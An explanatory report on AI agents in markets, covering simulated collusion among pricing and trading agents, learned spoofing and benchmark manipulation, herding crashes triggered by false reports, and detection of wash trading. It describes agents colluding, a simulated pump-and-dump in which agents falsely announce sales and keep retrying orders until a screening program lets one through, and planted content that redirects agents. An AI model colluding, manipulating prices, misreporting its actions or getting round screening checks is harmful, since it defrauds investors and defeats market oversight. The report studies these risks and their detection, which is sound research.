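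Businesses have begun to let AI models set real prices. According to Fish and colleagues, Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. So far, the evidence that language-model agents collude comes from simulations with simple demand and a few sellers. To run a study like the one of German petrol stations, researchers would need to know when each competitor switched to such an agent, and companies rarely announce this.

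## Trading agents in simulated financial markets

Shopkeepers can usually see their rivals' prices, but traders in a financial market often see only the combined effect of everyone's orders. This makes collusion harder, because traders are less likely to notice when one of them stops cooperating. AI traders in simulated markets have still made nearly as much money as a cartel would, though often without any threat of punishment for those who stop cooperating. When informed traders trade less on what they know, for whatever reason, the price reflects less of their information.

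### The Kyle model with two informed traders

Albert Kyle's 1985 model, the source of Kyle's lambda, has three kinds of participant. Informed traders know the difference, *v*, between an asset's true value and what everyone else expects it to be. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker sets the price at its best estimate of the asset's value, but it sees only the total of all orders, so it can't tell whether a large total comes from informed traders.

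Suppose that *v* and the noise traders' total order both average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. Each of two informed traders orders β units for every dollar of *v*, and the price moves by λ dollars per unit of total orders. If the other trader orders β₂, the first trader's average profit is

β₁(1 − λ(β₁ + β₂))

A larger order earns a profit on more units, but it also pushes the price towards the true value, which reduces the profit per unit. The best choice is β₁ = (1 − λβ₂)/(2λ), so when both traders choose this way, β₁ = β₂ = 1/(3λ).

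The market maker's best estimate depends in turn on how heavily the informed traders trade:

λ = 2β/(4β² + 1)

Solving the two equations gives β = 0.71 and λ = 0.47. A cartel would instead choose a total order of 1/(2λ) = 1.06, which maximises joint profit, and split the order equally.

| | Competing traders | Cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Order per dollar of *v*, each trader | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Average profit, each trader | 23.6 cents | 26.5 cents |
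| Average rise in price when the asset is worth $1 more than expected | 67 cents | 50 cents |
| Share of the variation in total orders that reflects information | 67% | 53% |

The cartel earns 9/8 of the competitive profit, and the price becomes less informative. The last row compares the variance of the informed orders, (2β)², with the noise traders' variance of 1. Noise accounts for one third of the price's variance under competition and nearly half under the cartel.

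*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) uses these benchmarks, which assume that the market maker never adjusts its λ. The cartel's extra profit therefore comes from the market maker. If the market maker learned how the cartel trades, each member would do best to order 0.50 and would earn only about 6% more than under competition. That extra profit would come from the noise traders, and information would account for 50% of the variation in orders.

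Each member has an incentive to cheat. A trader that raises its order from 0.53 to 0.80 increases its profit to 29.8 cents and reduces its partner's to 19.9. Cheating would be unprofitable under the grim trigger formula if both traders have a discount factor of at least 0.53, a condition that is easy to meet. But the partner may not notice the cheating, because when *v* is $1 it adds 0.27 units to a total that random orders typically move by a whole unit.

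Tran and Yu told two agents to order 0.35 each per dollar of *v*, and to punish whenever the total looked too large. Noise triggered the punishment so often that the agents together ordered 0.97 per dollar instead of the agreed 0.70.

### Punishment and bad luck

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replaced the informed traders with Q-learning programs. They also added investors who ignore news, buying when the price is below its usual level and selling when it is above. When there are many of these investors, they absorb the informed traders' orders with little effect on the price. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of each market with two informed programs, and stopped each one only when neither program's strategy had changed for a million periods.

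When there were many such investors and little noise, the programs captured about 75% of the possible gain from collusion, and their profits were about 10% higher than under competition. To find out why, Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single period. It gained and the other lost. In the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual, then gradually returned to cautious trading. The programs did not react to small unexpected price changes but reacted about equally to medium and large ones, as if they treated any change above a threshold as a sign that the other was trading aggressively. When the researchers removed the previous period's price from the programs' memory, the extra profit disappeared.

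In very noisy markets, a program that traded aggressively for one period met no response at all. Yet the programs still captured a large share of the possible gain from collusion. The reason lies in how a Q-learning program updates its estimate of what an action is worth. Ignoring later periods, the rule is

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest profit

where α, the forgetting rate, is the weight on the latest result. Suppose that a large order earns $1 on average and a small one 90 cents, that the program has learned this correctly, and that α is 0.1. The program then places a large order just as the noise traders happen to buy heavily too, and loses $5. Its estimate for large orders falls to 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $5, or 40 cents. It switches to small orders and, once it has stopped experimenting, never finds out that the loss was bad luck.

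Good luck doesn't have the lasting effect that bad luck does, because the program keeps placing large orders until their average profit becomes clear. Large orders also produce the worst losses, so the programs gradually stop placing them and end up trading as cautiously as a cartel. With a forgetting rate of 0.001, the same loss would reduce the estimate only to 99.4 cents. The bias also largely disappeared in the simulations when the forgetting rate was close to zero.

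Dou and colleagues call the two mechanisms "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". Other results support the distinction. More patient programs colluded more successfully in the quiet market, as expected if the threat of punishment restrains them, but patience hardly mattered in the noisy one. Adding traders eventually weakened collusion in the quiet market. In the noisy market, the researchers report that traders captured a larger share of the possible gain as their number increased from two to nine, although the researchers' theory predicts a fall.

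Punishment also required enough investors who ignore news. When there were few of them, as in the case closest to Kyle's original model, only the learning bias produced extra profits, no matter how little noise there was.

The financial writer Aaron Brown objects to the researchers' use of the word "collusion". In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) argues that collusion means having a secret agreement, yet the researchers deny any "agreement, communication, or intent" in their abstract. The objection has little force against the results in quiet markets, because tacit collusion needs no agreement. It is stronger against the results in noisy markets, where neither program deters the other and the two share the same flaw, which is closer to correlated behaviour than to a cartel.

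Like the Q-learning sellers, these programs need far more training than a live market allows. The simulations ran for between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one period per second, 20 million periods would take more than seven months. A firm would have to train the programs in a simulator first and hope that the real market resembled it.

### Forcing one agent to cheat

Tran and Yu tested whether AI agents that earn cartel-like profits punish an agent that cheats. They paused a simulated market, copied it along with its agents, and forced one agent in the copy to deviate for one period. The original and the copy then continued with the same random draws, so any difference in the rival's behaviour came from the deviation. For example, if two sellers charge $1.81 and one cuts its price to $1.63 in the copy, a rival that charges $1.63 in the next period has matched the cut in full.

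Some response is normal even without collusion. In the pricing game from the earlier experiments, when a rival cuts its price, a seller that cares only about this week's profit cuts its own by 29% to 44% as much. Tran and Yu therefore counted a response as punishment only if it was larger than that and the deviation was not profitable. In the trading market, any significant increase in the rival's trading counted as a response.

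The experiments tested Q-learning programs, small language models trained with profit as the reward, and language models given only written instructions. The table shows some of the results.

| Agents | Share of the possible gain from collusion | Rival's response | Did deviating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trading** | | | |
| Q-learning | 46% | None | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against copies of itself | 123% | None | Yes |
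| **Pricing** | | | |
| Q-learning | 86% | A cut 1.3 times as large | No |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that copied its last price | 96% | None | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that often cheated | 96% | An equal cut | No |
| GPT-5.2, instructions only | 27% | An equal cut | Unclear |

The Q-learning programs punished price cuts, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but in trading the learning bias made them cautious. Programs that gave no weight to future periods, and so had no incentive to avoid punishment, traded even less.

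Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, reached cartel profits in trading by accident. (Its 123% is within the margin of error of 100%.) It had learned to order exactly the value of *v* shown in its instructions, and did so even without a rival. That market had twice as much noise as the example above, which doubles the ideal orders. Competing traders should each order 1.41 per dollar of *v* and cartel members 1.06, so a habit of ordering 1.00 looks like collusion. With the original amount of noise, the same habit would earn each trader less than a quarter of the competitive profit. Another copy of the model did learn the habit in the market with the original noise, where it looked like fierce competition.

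The two Qwen3-0.6B pairs in the pricing game are harder to tell apart, because their prices and profits don't distinguish them. Both charged twice their cost and made about 1.5 times the competitive profit. The model in the first pair had trained against a rival that always copied its previous price, and had learned that cutting prices is unprofitable. That rival never cut first, so the model never learned to respond to a cut. The model in the second pair had trained against a rival that cheated by cutting its price in about half of all periods, and had learned to match those cuts. A newcomer that undercut by 10% would profit against the first pair but lose money against the second.

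Even the second pair deterred cheating only weakly. A rival could still profit from price cuts of up to 5%, and only four of the nine models trained in this way made a 10% cut unprofitable. Responding with a price war would have deterred the rival and earned more than matching its cuts, but no language model discovered this without help. The nine models had each tried a price war at most 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating. Q-learning programs, which try every price, learned to respond with price wars in 49 of 50 runs, but they had about thirty times as much experience. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into a tenth of the language model's responses, it learned to use them too, but mostly only in the situations where it had practised.

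None of the models that received only instructions punished a deviation in the trading market, and their profits were at or below the competitive level. Many barely adjusted their orders to the amount of noise. When noise rose from half to twice the standard amount, one pair's orders rose only from 0.80 to 0.93 per dollar of *v*, though competing traders' orders should have risen from 0.35 to 1.41. In the pricing game, GPT-5.2 was the only one of nine agents that punished deviations, and it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

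Two kinds of evidence used in earlier research proved unreliable. Fish and colleagues had inferred punishment partly from how one agent's price followed its rival's previous price, but Tran and Yu found the same pattern with an agent told to care only about the current period. Agents also wrote about retaliation much more often than they retaliated. Up to 16% of responses from the openly available models mentioned it, though none of these models punished a price cut.

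The test forces a deviation for only one period, so it could miss an agent that punishes only persistent cheating. It also requires a market that researchers can copy. The trained models had at most 4 billion parameters and faced one rival at a time. Larger models or longer training might produce stronger punishment.

### Learning to manipulate

Trading programs can also learn to manipulate a price without being told to. Megan Shearer, Gabriel Rauterberg and Michael Wellman demonstrated this in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2023). They simulated a market whose trades determined a benchmark, an official average price that outside contracts refer to. They gave one trading program a motive to manipulate the benchmark by having it hold contracts whose value depended on it, then trained the program to maximise its total profit. By trial and error, it learned to accept losses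 on its trades because it gained more on the contracts. Buying Bitcoin at a loss to win a five-minute bet works the same way.

Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them. A trader who wants to sell might display a large order to buy, wait for others to take it as a sign of demand and raise their prices, sell to them, and cancel the order. The trader doesn't have to make a false statement, because the order book is itself a public indicator. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Byrd trained a trading agent that discovered spoofing as a strategy. Byrd also built a program that recognised spoofing and used it to discourage the agent from spoofing.

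How well spoofing works depends on how strongly prices follow the visible orders. Nandi and colleagues examined five Nasdaq stocks on one day in 2012. When waiting buy orders outweighed sell orders, the prices of Intel and Microsoft tended to rise within a second, and in the opposite case they tended to fall. The link was very weak for Apple, Amazon and Google. The data show that orders predicted prices, but not that a false order would have moved prices as much.

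Language models doing ordinary trading jobs behaved differently from Byrd's agent. Nandi and colleagues had two Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, either buy a fixed quantity cheaply or make a market by continuously offering to buy and sell. In many of the 1,680 simulated sessions, prices responded to displayed orders, so a spoofer could have influenced them. The surveillance rules detected no spoofing, but they did detect self-trades, in which a model's new order matched one of its own standing offers. With no controls and no reminder about conduct, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 market-making sessions. A one-sentence reminder reduced the number to 2.

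On a real exchange, such trades would add to the reported volume as wash trading does, even though they were only careless. Sonnet refused all 240 of the researchers' explicit requests to design a spoofing strategy.

That is reassuring about two models on two tasks, in sessions of 12 simulated minutes, but less informative about a language model trained on trading profits. Byrd's agent learned to spoof because its training rewarded the results, whereas the Claude models received no such training. Tran and Yu's experiments suggest that a trained model would learn a profitable trick only if it tried the trick often enough to detect the profit.

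### Can AI traders pool what they know?

Robinhood announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts. If many agents trade in prediction markets, the odds will depend on whether they can learn from one another's trades. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested this in simulated markets with three AI traders each. A contract paid $1 if the answer to a question was yes. No trader knew the answer, but the three traders' private clues together revealed it. They could always trade with an automated market maker, much as on Manifold.

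Galanis varied how much the traders had to infer from each other. In the easiest version, each needed to work out only one other trader's clue. The hardest was based on a puzzle in which each person in a group can see every face but their own, and everyone knows that at least one face is muddy. If you see exactly one muddy face and its owner doesn't realise it's muddy, yours must be muddy too, because otherwise the owner would have seen only clean faces and known. Similarly, traders sometimes have to learn from the fact that someone didn't make a trade.

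The main experiment covered 1,772 markets and eight models, mostly small or older ones such as Claude Haiku and GPT-4o.

| Difficulty | Probability the median market gave the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Easy | Almost 100% |
| Medium | Almost 100% |
| Hard | 73% |
| Very hard | 50% |

In the hardest version, the median price was no better than a coin toss, even though the traders held all the information they needed. People also tend to struggle when a problem requires more than two steps of reasoning about what others know. Some markets did much worse than the median, with prices close to certainty on the wrong side. This happened less often with teams of more capable models.

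In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better than the earlier ones in the three easier versions. In the hardest version they were right no more often, but their prices tended to stay near 50%, whereas the earlier models' prices had strongly favored the wrong answer. This is an improvement for anyone who reads the odds, because a price of 50% doesn't mislead them. Models have advanced quickly since April, so current ones may be able to solve the hardest version.

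Telling the agents to think strategically about all future rounds, instead of only the current one, made no significant difference to accuracy. Neither did letting them post public comments or trade for longer. Theory predicts this for these contracts if traders are fully rational, but the agents' messages suggest that they were instead unable to plan ahead. In 99% of markets, their public comments were on average much shorter than their private notes and left out much of the reasoning. Markets lasted three, six or nine rounds, and the agents revealed more of what they knew in rounds 3, 6 and 9. They did this even in rounds 3 and 6 of nine-round markets, when they still had information worth hiding. They seem to have had some idea of when to hide information, but collusion that rests on future punishment would also require the ability to plan ahead.

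Galanis also started the markets at 30, 50 or 70 cents to see whether a misleading starting price would mislead the traders. On average the starting price had no detectable effect, because traders who could work out the answer moved the price to the correct level from any starting point, but it did matter in the hardest version. This fits what happened on Manifold, where false prices lasted longest in markets that few knowledgeable people visited. The experiment is a mild test of manipulation, since nobody kept pushing the price back after the agents had corrected it.

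## Agents that share a model and agents that share a plan

Each trader in Galanis's markets held a different clue, so they could learn from one another. Agents that run on the same model and read the same news have much less to learn from each other, and they tend to make the same mistakes. Agents can also act together because someone gave them a common goal and told them who their partners are. Simulations show that both kinds of behaviour can move public indicators, but the evidence from real markets is much weaker.

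### What ten similar forecasters are worth

Averaging many forecasts works because independent errors cancel. Suppose that *n* forecasters each make an error with variance σ², and that the correlation between any two errors is *r*. The variance of their average error is

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

For *m* independent forecasters it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasters:

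*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0, ten forecasters count as ten. If *r* is 1, they count as one.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, estimated that ten agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The agents bet in a simulated market on which of two answers to a question was correct. Solving 1.4 = 10/(1 + 9*r*) gives a correlation of about 0.68. The researchers measured 0.70 in this market, and an average of 0.68 for agents on the same model across four models.

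As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, which is 1.47 for a correlation of 0.68. Adding more agents therefore achieves very little:

| Forecasters | Effective number if *r* = 0.68 | Effective number if *r* = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.34 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.17 |
| 40 | 1.45 | 2.41 |
| 1,000 | 1.47 | 2.50 |

The experimental results matched the formula. With 5 to 40 agents, the effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48, and the market's answer was right 66% to 70% of the time. A single agent was right 70% of the time.

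The right-hand column uses the average correlation between agents on different models. A thousand agents could not all run on different models, so a real mixture would fall somewhere between the columns. Giving agents on one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, nearly as much as changing the model did.

Much of the similarity seems to come from preference optimisation, a late stage of training that teaches a model to favour answers people prefer. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an openly available model, this stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. It also raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, so the members of a crowd can become more accurate even as they become less independent.

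These figures may exaggerate the problem for election forecasts, because the questions were about common misconceptions, which different models are likely to have learned from the same texts. People's errors would also be correlated, since some questions are harder than others, and the experiment had no human comparison group.

### How shared errors become one large order

In a market, correlated errors add up to an order. Suppose that a thousand agents with different owners each buy or sell $100 of contracts by mistake, and that either direction is equally likely. If their mistakes are independent, most of the purchases and sales cancel, leaving a typical imbalance (one standard deviation) of $100 × √1,000, or about $3,200. If the mistakes are correlated, it is

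$100 × √(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*))

| Correlation between traders | Typical combined order | Compared with independent traders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3,200 | – |
| 0.05 | $22,600 | 7 times as large |
| 0.40 | $63,300 | 20 times as large |
| 0.68 | $82,500 | 26 times as large |

Switching from one model to several would reduce the order only from 26 to about 20 times the independent level. Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice between any two accounts, makes a large difference across a thousand accounts.

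### More capable models made more similar trades

Answers to quiz questions may not predict trades well, so Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured trading decisions directly in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They showed seven models the same 64 market situations. From each decision they removed the part that responded to the gap between the asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left, such as reactions to recent price moves. Averaging this remainder across any number of these models could not reduce its variance below about half that of a single model, which implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models.

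The correlation was higher between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues suggest that capable models may detect the same patterns in the data, or that similar training may lead them to the same responses, but they did not test either explanation. The evidence is weaker than the statistical tests imply, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and so overlap heavily.

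Acting alike made prices more accurate when the agents had accurate information. In a simulated market, the asset's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. The researchers replaced traders who bought and sold at random with AI agents that all ran on the same model. The more random traders they replaced, the closer the price stayed to the true value. With only AI agents trading, the price was off by an average of $1.33 to $2.10, depending on the model.

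The researchers then gave every agent, in every round, eight comments claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. An agent that believed them would read a $120 estimate as $92 to $96 and sell at $100 when it should have bought. When only AI agents traded, the price error was five to seven times as large as when only random traders did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 54% and 68% for the others. All three traded in the right direction every time when the comments were neutral.

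This result is mainly evidence about shared information. The comments contained instructions to trade on the lower estimate, and no other comments contradicted them. Agents running on different models would have read the same text and could easily have made the same mistake, so using models from several companies might not have prevented it.

### How many agents it took to cause a crash

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, looked for the point at which similar reactions cause a crash. They first asked three models what to do with 300 shares of a company after an unsourced report that regulators were investigating its accounts. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares.

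The researchers then simulated a market in which up to 800 agents made decisions with these measured frequencies. The stock was worth $100, each agent made a decision every four minutes, and a fall of at least 5% counted as a crash. Without any agents, the false report lowered the price by 0.1%. With agents that behaved like DeepSeek, the results were as follows:

| Agents | Shares they held | Runs that ended in a crash |
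|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 | 2% |
| 150 | 45,000 | 30% |
| 200 | 60,000 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 90,000 or more | 100% |

The speed of the sales mattered as well as their size. Other traders in the simulation bought 80 shares per second for every dollar that the price was below $100, so steady sales of *s* shares per second should lower the price by about *s*/80 dollars. With 200 agents, of whom 14 in 15 saw the report, the agents sold about 56,000 shares in four minutes, or 233 per second. Spread evenly, those sales would lower the price by only $2.90.

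The price fell further because each agent sold everything in one order, and several orders sometimes arrived close together. When each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents never caused a crash. With 400 agents, the same formula gives a fall of $5.80 even for steady sales. Those agents crashed the market in every run, whether or not they split their orders.

Varying the agents' schedules reduced crashes more than varying their models. When each agent traded at its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of runs, though 600 still caused one in 97%. Mixing the three models made almost no difference, because all of them usually sold in response to the report.

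Some models also made a price fall worse without any false news. DeepSeek agents tended to sell once the price had dropped and they were losing money. When a large outside sale lowered the price by 9.2%, 400 such agents deepened the fall to 17.3%. Agents that behaved like Luna, which did not trade on price changes alone, had no effect.

The simulated stock was thinly traded, and it took more agents to crash a deeper market. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents that Robinhood reported by September 2026, but all 1,500 agents would have to hold the same stock and react in the same way. A single agent with a small account could move the price in the thin Polymarket congressional markets where $100 was enough to shift it by five cents.

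### How one false report moves agents that nobody controls

The person who writes the false report doesn't need to control or fund any of the agents, because their owners supply the money and bear the losses. In the simulated crash with 400 agents, the owners lost 5.2% of their holdings, or about $620,000 in total. A manipulator could profit by selling borrowed shares before publishing the report and buying them back after the fall. This also avoids the unraveling problem, because the agents are selling at the low price when the manipulator needs to buy.

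Wang and Saxena also tested the models on hoaxes that had moved real markets. In 2000, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex cut its market value by $2.2 billion within 16 minutes. All three models sold every time in response to it. In response to a false tweet that hackers sent from the Associated Press account in 2013, DeepSeek and Gemini sold at least 96% of the time, while Luna almost always kept its shares and usually replied that the news needed confirmation.

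The researchers had replaced Barack Obama's name in the tweet with "the President". When they put it back, Gemini sold only 28% of the time, apparently because it recognised the old hoax, which it could not do with a new one.

False social-media posts can have a similar effect. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) had AI systems trade Apple shares using data from November 2021. When 45% of the posts the systems read were false and negative, a single-agent system's return fell by 5.7 percentage points. The return fell by 3.6 points in a system where separate agents analysed social media, news and company accounts before another agent combined their views, and by 2.2 points where two agents combined them. False posts that were randomly positive or negative did little harm. The test covered one stock for one month and assumed that the false posts would reach the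 system.

Checking a second source can stop such an attack if nearly all agents do it. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the false report had no effect through the agents when every agent required confirmation. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, 88% of runs still ended in a crash. A simple rule that froze the agents' orders after a sudden fall, without waiting for the model's output, reduced the average maximum fall from about 9.6% to 1.1%.

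US exchanges pause trading in a large stock when its price moves too far from its average over the previous five minutes. No pause started after the false report because the agents sold slowly enough for that average to fall as well.

### A launch, a promotion and an exit

Agents with a shared plan don't have to act alike, because they can divide the work. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Says Yes*, put ten agents on a virtual exchange where they could send messages, trade and create their own tokens. All ten ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, but they had different roles and between $10,000 and $500,000 of simulated money. In one run, they carried out a pump-and-dump, a scheme in which organisers promote an asset they own and then sell it to the people they have attracted:

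1. In round 1, a rich trader called GoldenWhale created a token called MOON and kept about 35 million units. It privately told a promoter, CryptoGuru, that it held over 70% of the supply, and asked for posts about "community momentum".
2. In round 2, CryptoGuru bought some MOON and publicly predicted that the price would rise three to five times. Privately, it planned to sell in round 5. A small trader, HappyTrader, bought 1.8 million units and cited CryptoGuru's analysis.
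3. In round 3, both organisers announced that they had sold, although a screening program had blocked their orders. HappyTrader then sold half of its MOON.
4. In rounds 49 to 52, GoldenWhale tried to sell four more times, and the program blocked every attempt. In round 53 the program, which judged each request separately, flagged another request but let it through. GoldenWhale's balance fell to zero in that round.

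The study does not show agents inventing the scheme, because the researchers prescribed these roles. They instructed GoldenWhale to launch a token, recruit the promoter, attract small traders and plan an exit, and gave MOON as an example name. They told the small traders to trust confident social signals. The agents chose their own words, trades and timing, which suggests that an operator could assign such a scheme without scripting each step.

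There is little evidence that the scheme made much money. HappyTrader's cash fell by about $4,000 in the round when it bought MOON and rose by about $4,100 in the round when it sold half, so it seems to have recovered its money. GoldenWhale's cash fell by $15,000 at the launch and rose by about $17,000 at the exit. Other trades in the same rounds may have affected these figures.

### What changed when agents knew their teammates

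The agents in another simulation had a goal but no assigned tactics. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, a study led by researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) and the University of Naples, built a social network modelled on X with 50 AI agents. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. The researchers compared three conditions:

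- **Common goal:** the campaign agents knew the goal but not who else was working towards it.
- **Known teammates:** they also had a list of the other campaign agents.
- **Joint decisions:** every five rounds, each agent also reviewed the campaign's results and proposed three tactics. A separate agent combined the proposals into a ranked list of five.

The agents coordinated more when they had more information about each other. They formed a denser network, wrote more similar posts and re-shared more of the same material, and the hashtag spread sooner. Agents that knew only who their teammates were coordinated nearly as much as agents that held regular strategy sessions.

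The agents began to amplify one another because they treated a teammate's support for a post as a reason to add their own. One agent wanted to retweet a post "because it has already gained engagement from several teammates" (Ballon, 2026, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*). Each re-share therefore made the next one more likely, although nobody had told the agents to amplify one another.

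Re-sharing teammates' posts could be effective against count-based signals. If ten agents each write one post and re-share all their teammates' posts, every post gets nine re-shares and the group produces 90. A hundred agents would produce 9,900, with 99 for each post. The operator's main contribution is the list of accounts, because agents that shared only a model and a goal wouldn't know which posts to support and so could not do this reliably.

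Ballon reports that a later version with 500 agents gave consistent results. However, the ordinary users were also AI agents, so the experiment can't show whether people would have adopted the hashtag. It also did not involve a price or a rating.

### What AI agents have done outside simulations

Nobody appears to have documented a case from 2026 in which AI agents jointly moved a real market price or product rating, though such cases may exist. The closest known examples, which are inconclusive, come from Moltbook, a Reddit-style site for AI agents that opened in late January.

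Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* reports that agents on Moltbook launched and promoted digital coins, sometimes in a pump-and-dump pattern. Nearly 20% of the posts the researchers analysed were about cryptocurrency or AI-driven finance. The coin promotion resembles the MOON scheme, except that the tokens were real, but it doesn't show that the agents moved any coin's price.

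Trading did surge at the time. The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral* reports that users of Clanker, a service for launching tokens, created 21,870 of them on February 2. Daily trading volume on Clanker had passed $364 million two days earlier. One Moltbook-themed token, which had no official connection to the site, rose by more than 7,000%, according to TokenPost. Moltbook was attracting enormous attention from people, who could have done most of the buying.

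The evidence about posts and votes is more direct. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) describes coordinated agents that comment and upvote to manipulate what others see on such sites. *No Agent's Land* documents posting campaigns on Moltbook that could produce thousands of posts in minutes. The Decoder describes a live test in which researchers planted content that led hundreds of agents they did not run to fetch material from outside the site. The planted content is the nearest real equivalent of the false report in Wang and Saxena's simulation, though the agents did not trade on it.

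Even these accounts may not have been independent agents. The security firm Wiz could access about 1.5 million of the tokens that prove an agent's identity on Moltbook, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*. Anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent, so one person with a script could have looked like a crowd of AI agents.

The same uncertainty affects crypto projects that claim to run AI traders. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) examined ten prominent ones and found that only three actively traded with pooled funds. Four had public wallet addresses, but the researchers still couldn't tell whether a program or a person had started each trade.

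By November 2025, the tokens of 11 agent-run funds in a separate sample had fallen by an average of 93% from their peaks. Holders had lost $191.7 million overall, while the top 1% of wallets had captured 81% of the gains. Yu and colleagues attribute this pattern, which resembles a pump-and-dump, to hype about AI rather than explicit coordination. Although two of the three researchers work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investor, their explanation is plausible because other speculative tokens fell over the same period.

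The price of an AI agent's token may depend little on the agent's own trades. In November 2025, the token of AIXBT, an agent that posts trading tips, had 421,080 holders, but the agent managed only $3,393. It could hardly have moved the token's price by trading with so little money, though its posts might have.

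## How coordinated manipulation is detected

A platform can detect that a thousand accounts are acting together without knowing whether people or programs run them. Many checks, such as Arena's logins and the attention tests in survey panels, apply to one account at a time. An AI agent with a believable history can pass them, and every account in a coordinated group may look ordinary by itself. The relationships between the accounts are harder to disguise, because the accounts have to act on the same product or contract to move its rating or price. Investigators therefore compare accounts to check whether they behave as independently as strangers would.

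### Finding accounts that act together

Suppose 1,000 accounts on a review site each review 20 of its 10,000 products in a month. A common network method takes each of the 499,500 possible pairs of accounts and counts how many products both reviewed within an hour of each other.

The next step is to estimate how many of these matches would occur by chance. If all products were equally popular, two independent accounts would have 20 × 20/10,000 = 0.04 products in common on average. But customers concentrate on bestsellers. If the 100 most popular products attract half of all reviews, the average rises to about 1. Two reviews posted at random times in a 30-day month have about a 1 in 360 chance of falling within an hour of each other, so the average pair of accounts has about 1/360 of a match.

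| Matches between two accounts | Pairs that chance would produce |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1,400 |
| At least 2 | 2 |
| At least 3 | 0.002 |

One match is therefore meaningless, but three are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Real people tend to post at the same times of day, which produces more matches than this calculation allows for. Analysts can correct for that by shuffling the data many times, while holding each account's activity, each product's popularity and the busy hours fixed, and counting the matches in each shuffled version.

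The last step is to link each pair of accounts with at least three matches and look for dense clusters. A single linked pair could be a couple who shop together. Twenty accounts form 190 pairs, and if 150 of those are linked, the accounts probably have something in common besides similar taste in products.

When AI agents vary their wording and timing, similar text no longer identifies them and the one-hour matches largely disappear, but the shared targets remain. In this example, the number of less popular products that two independent accounts have in common would be only about 0.01 on average. The chance that even one of the 499,500 pairs would share five of them is less than one in a million, regardless of what the accounts wrote or when they posted.

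This method has little data to use when accounts are new and have acted only once. Platforms can then compare when the accounts were created, which devices they use and who paid for them.

### Wash trading on Polymarket

Wash traders mostly trade with their own accounts or with accomplices. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a Columbia University study, used this pattern to search for them in every trade on Polymarket's order books from November 2022 to mid-October 2025. Wash trading can mislead people without moving a price because it inflates volume. People read volume as a sign of how many people are behind the odds, and Polymarket's home page ranks markets by their volume over the past day.

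The algorithm works as follows:

1. Each wallet gets a starting score between 0 and 1. This is the share of its trading that took place in markets where it closed a position at least once, meaning that it got rid of at least 99.5% of what it had held.
2. The wallet's score then becomes the average of its starting score and its trading partners' scores, weighted by how much it traded with each partner. The algorithm repeats this until the scores stop changing, which took 12 rounds.
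3. In each market, the algorithm flags trades between two wallets that both score above a cutoff. It chooses a cutoff between 0.8 and 0.99 at which the suspected wallets trade as little as possible with everyone else. If outsiders account for more than 10% of their trading at every cutoff, it flags nothing.

The second step separates wash traders from market makers, who also open and close positions all day. Suppose that ordinary customers have a score of 0.2. A market maker that always closes its positions but trades only with customers gets (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. Two wallets that always close their positions and do 99% of their trading with each other have a score *x* that satisfies

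*x* = (1 + 0.99*x* + 0.01 × 0.2)/2

so *x* is about 0.99.

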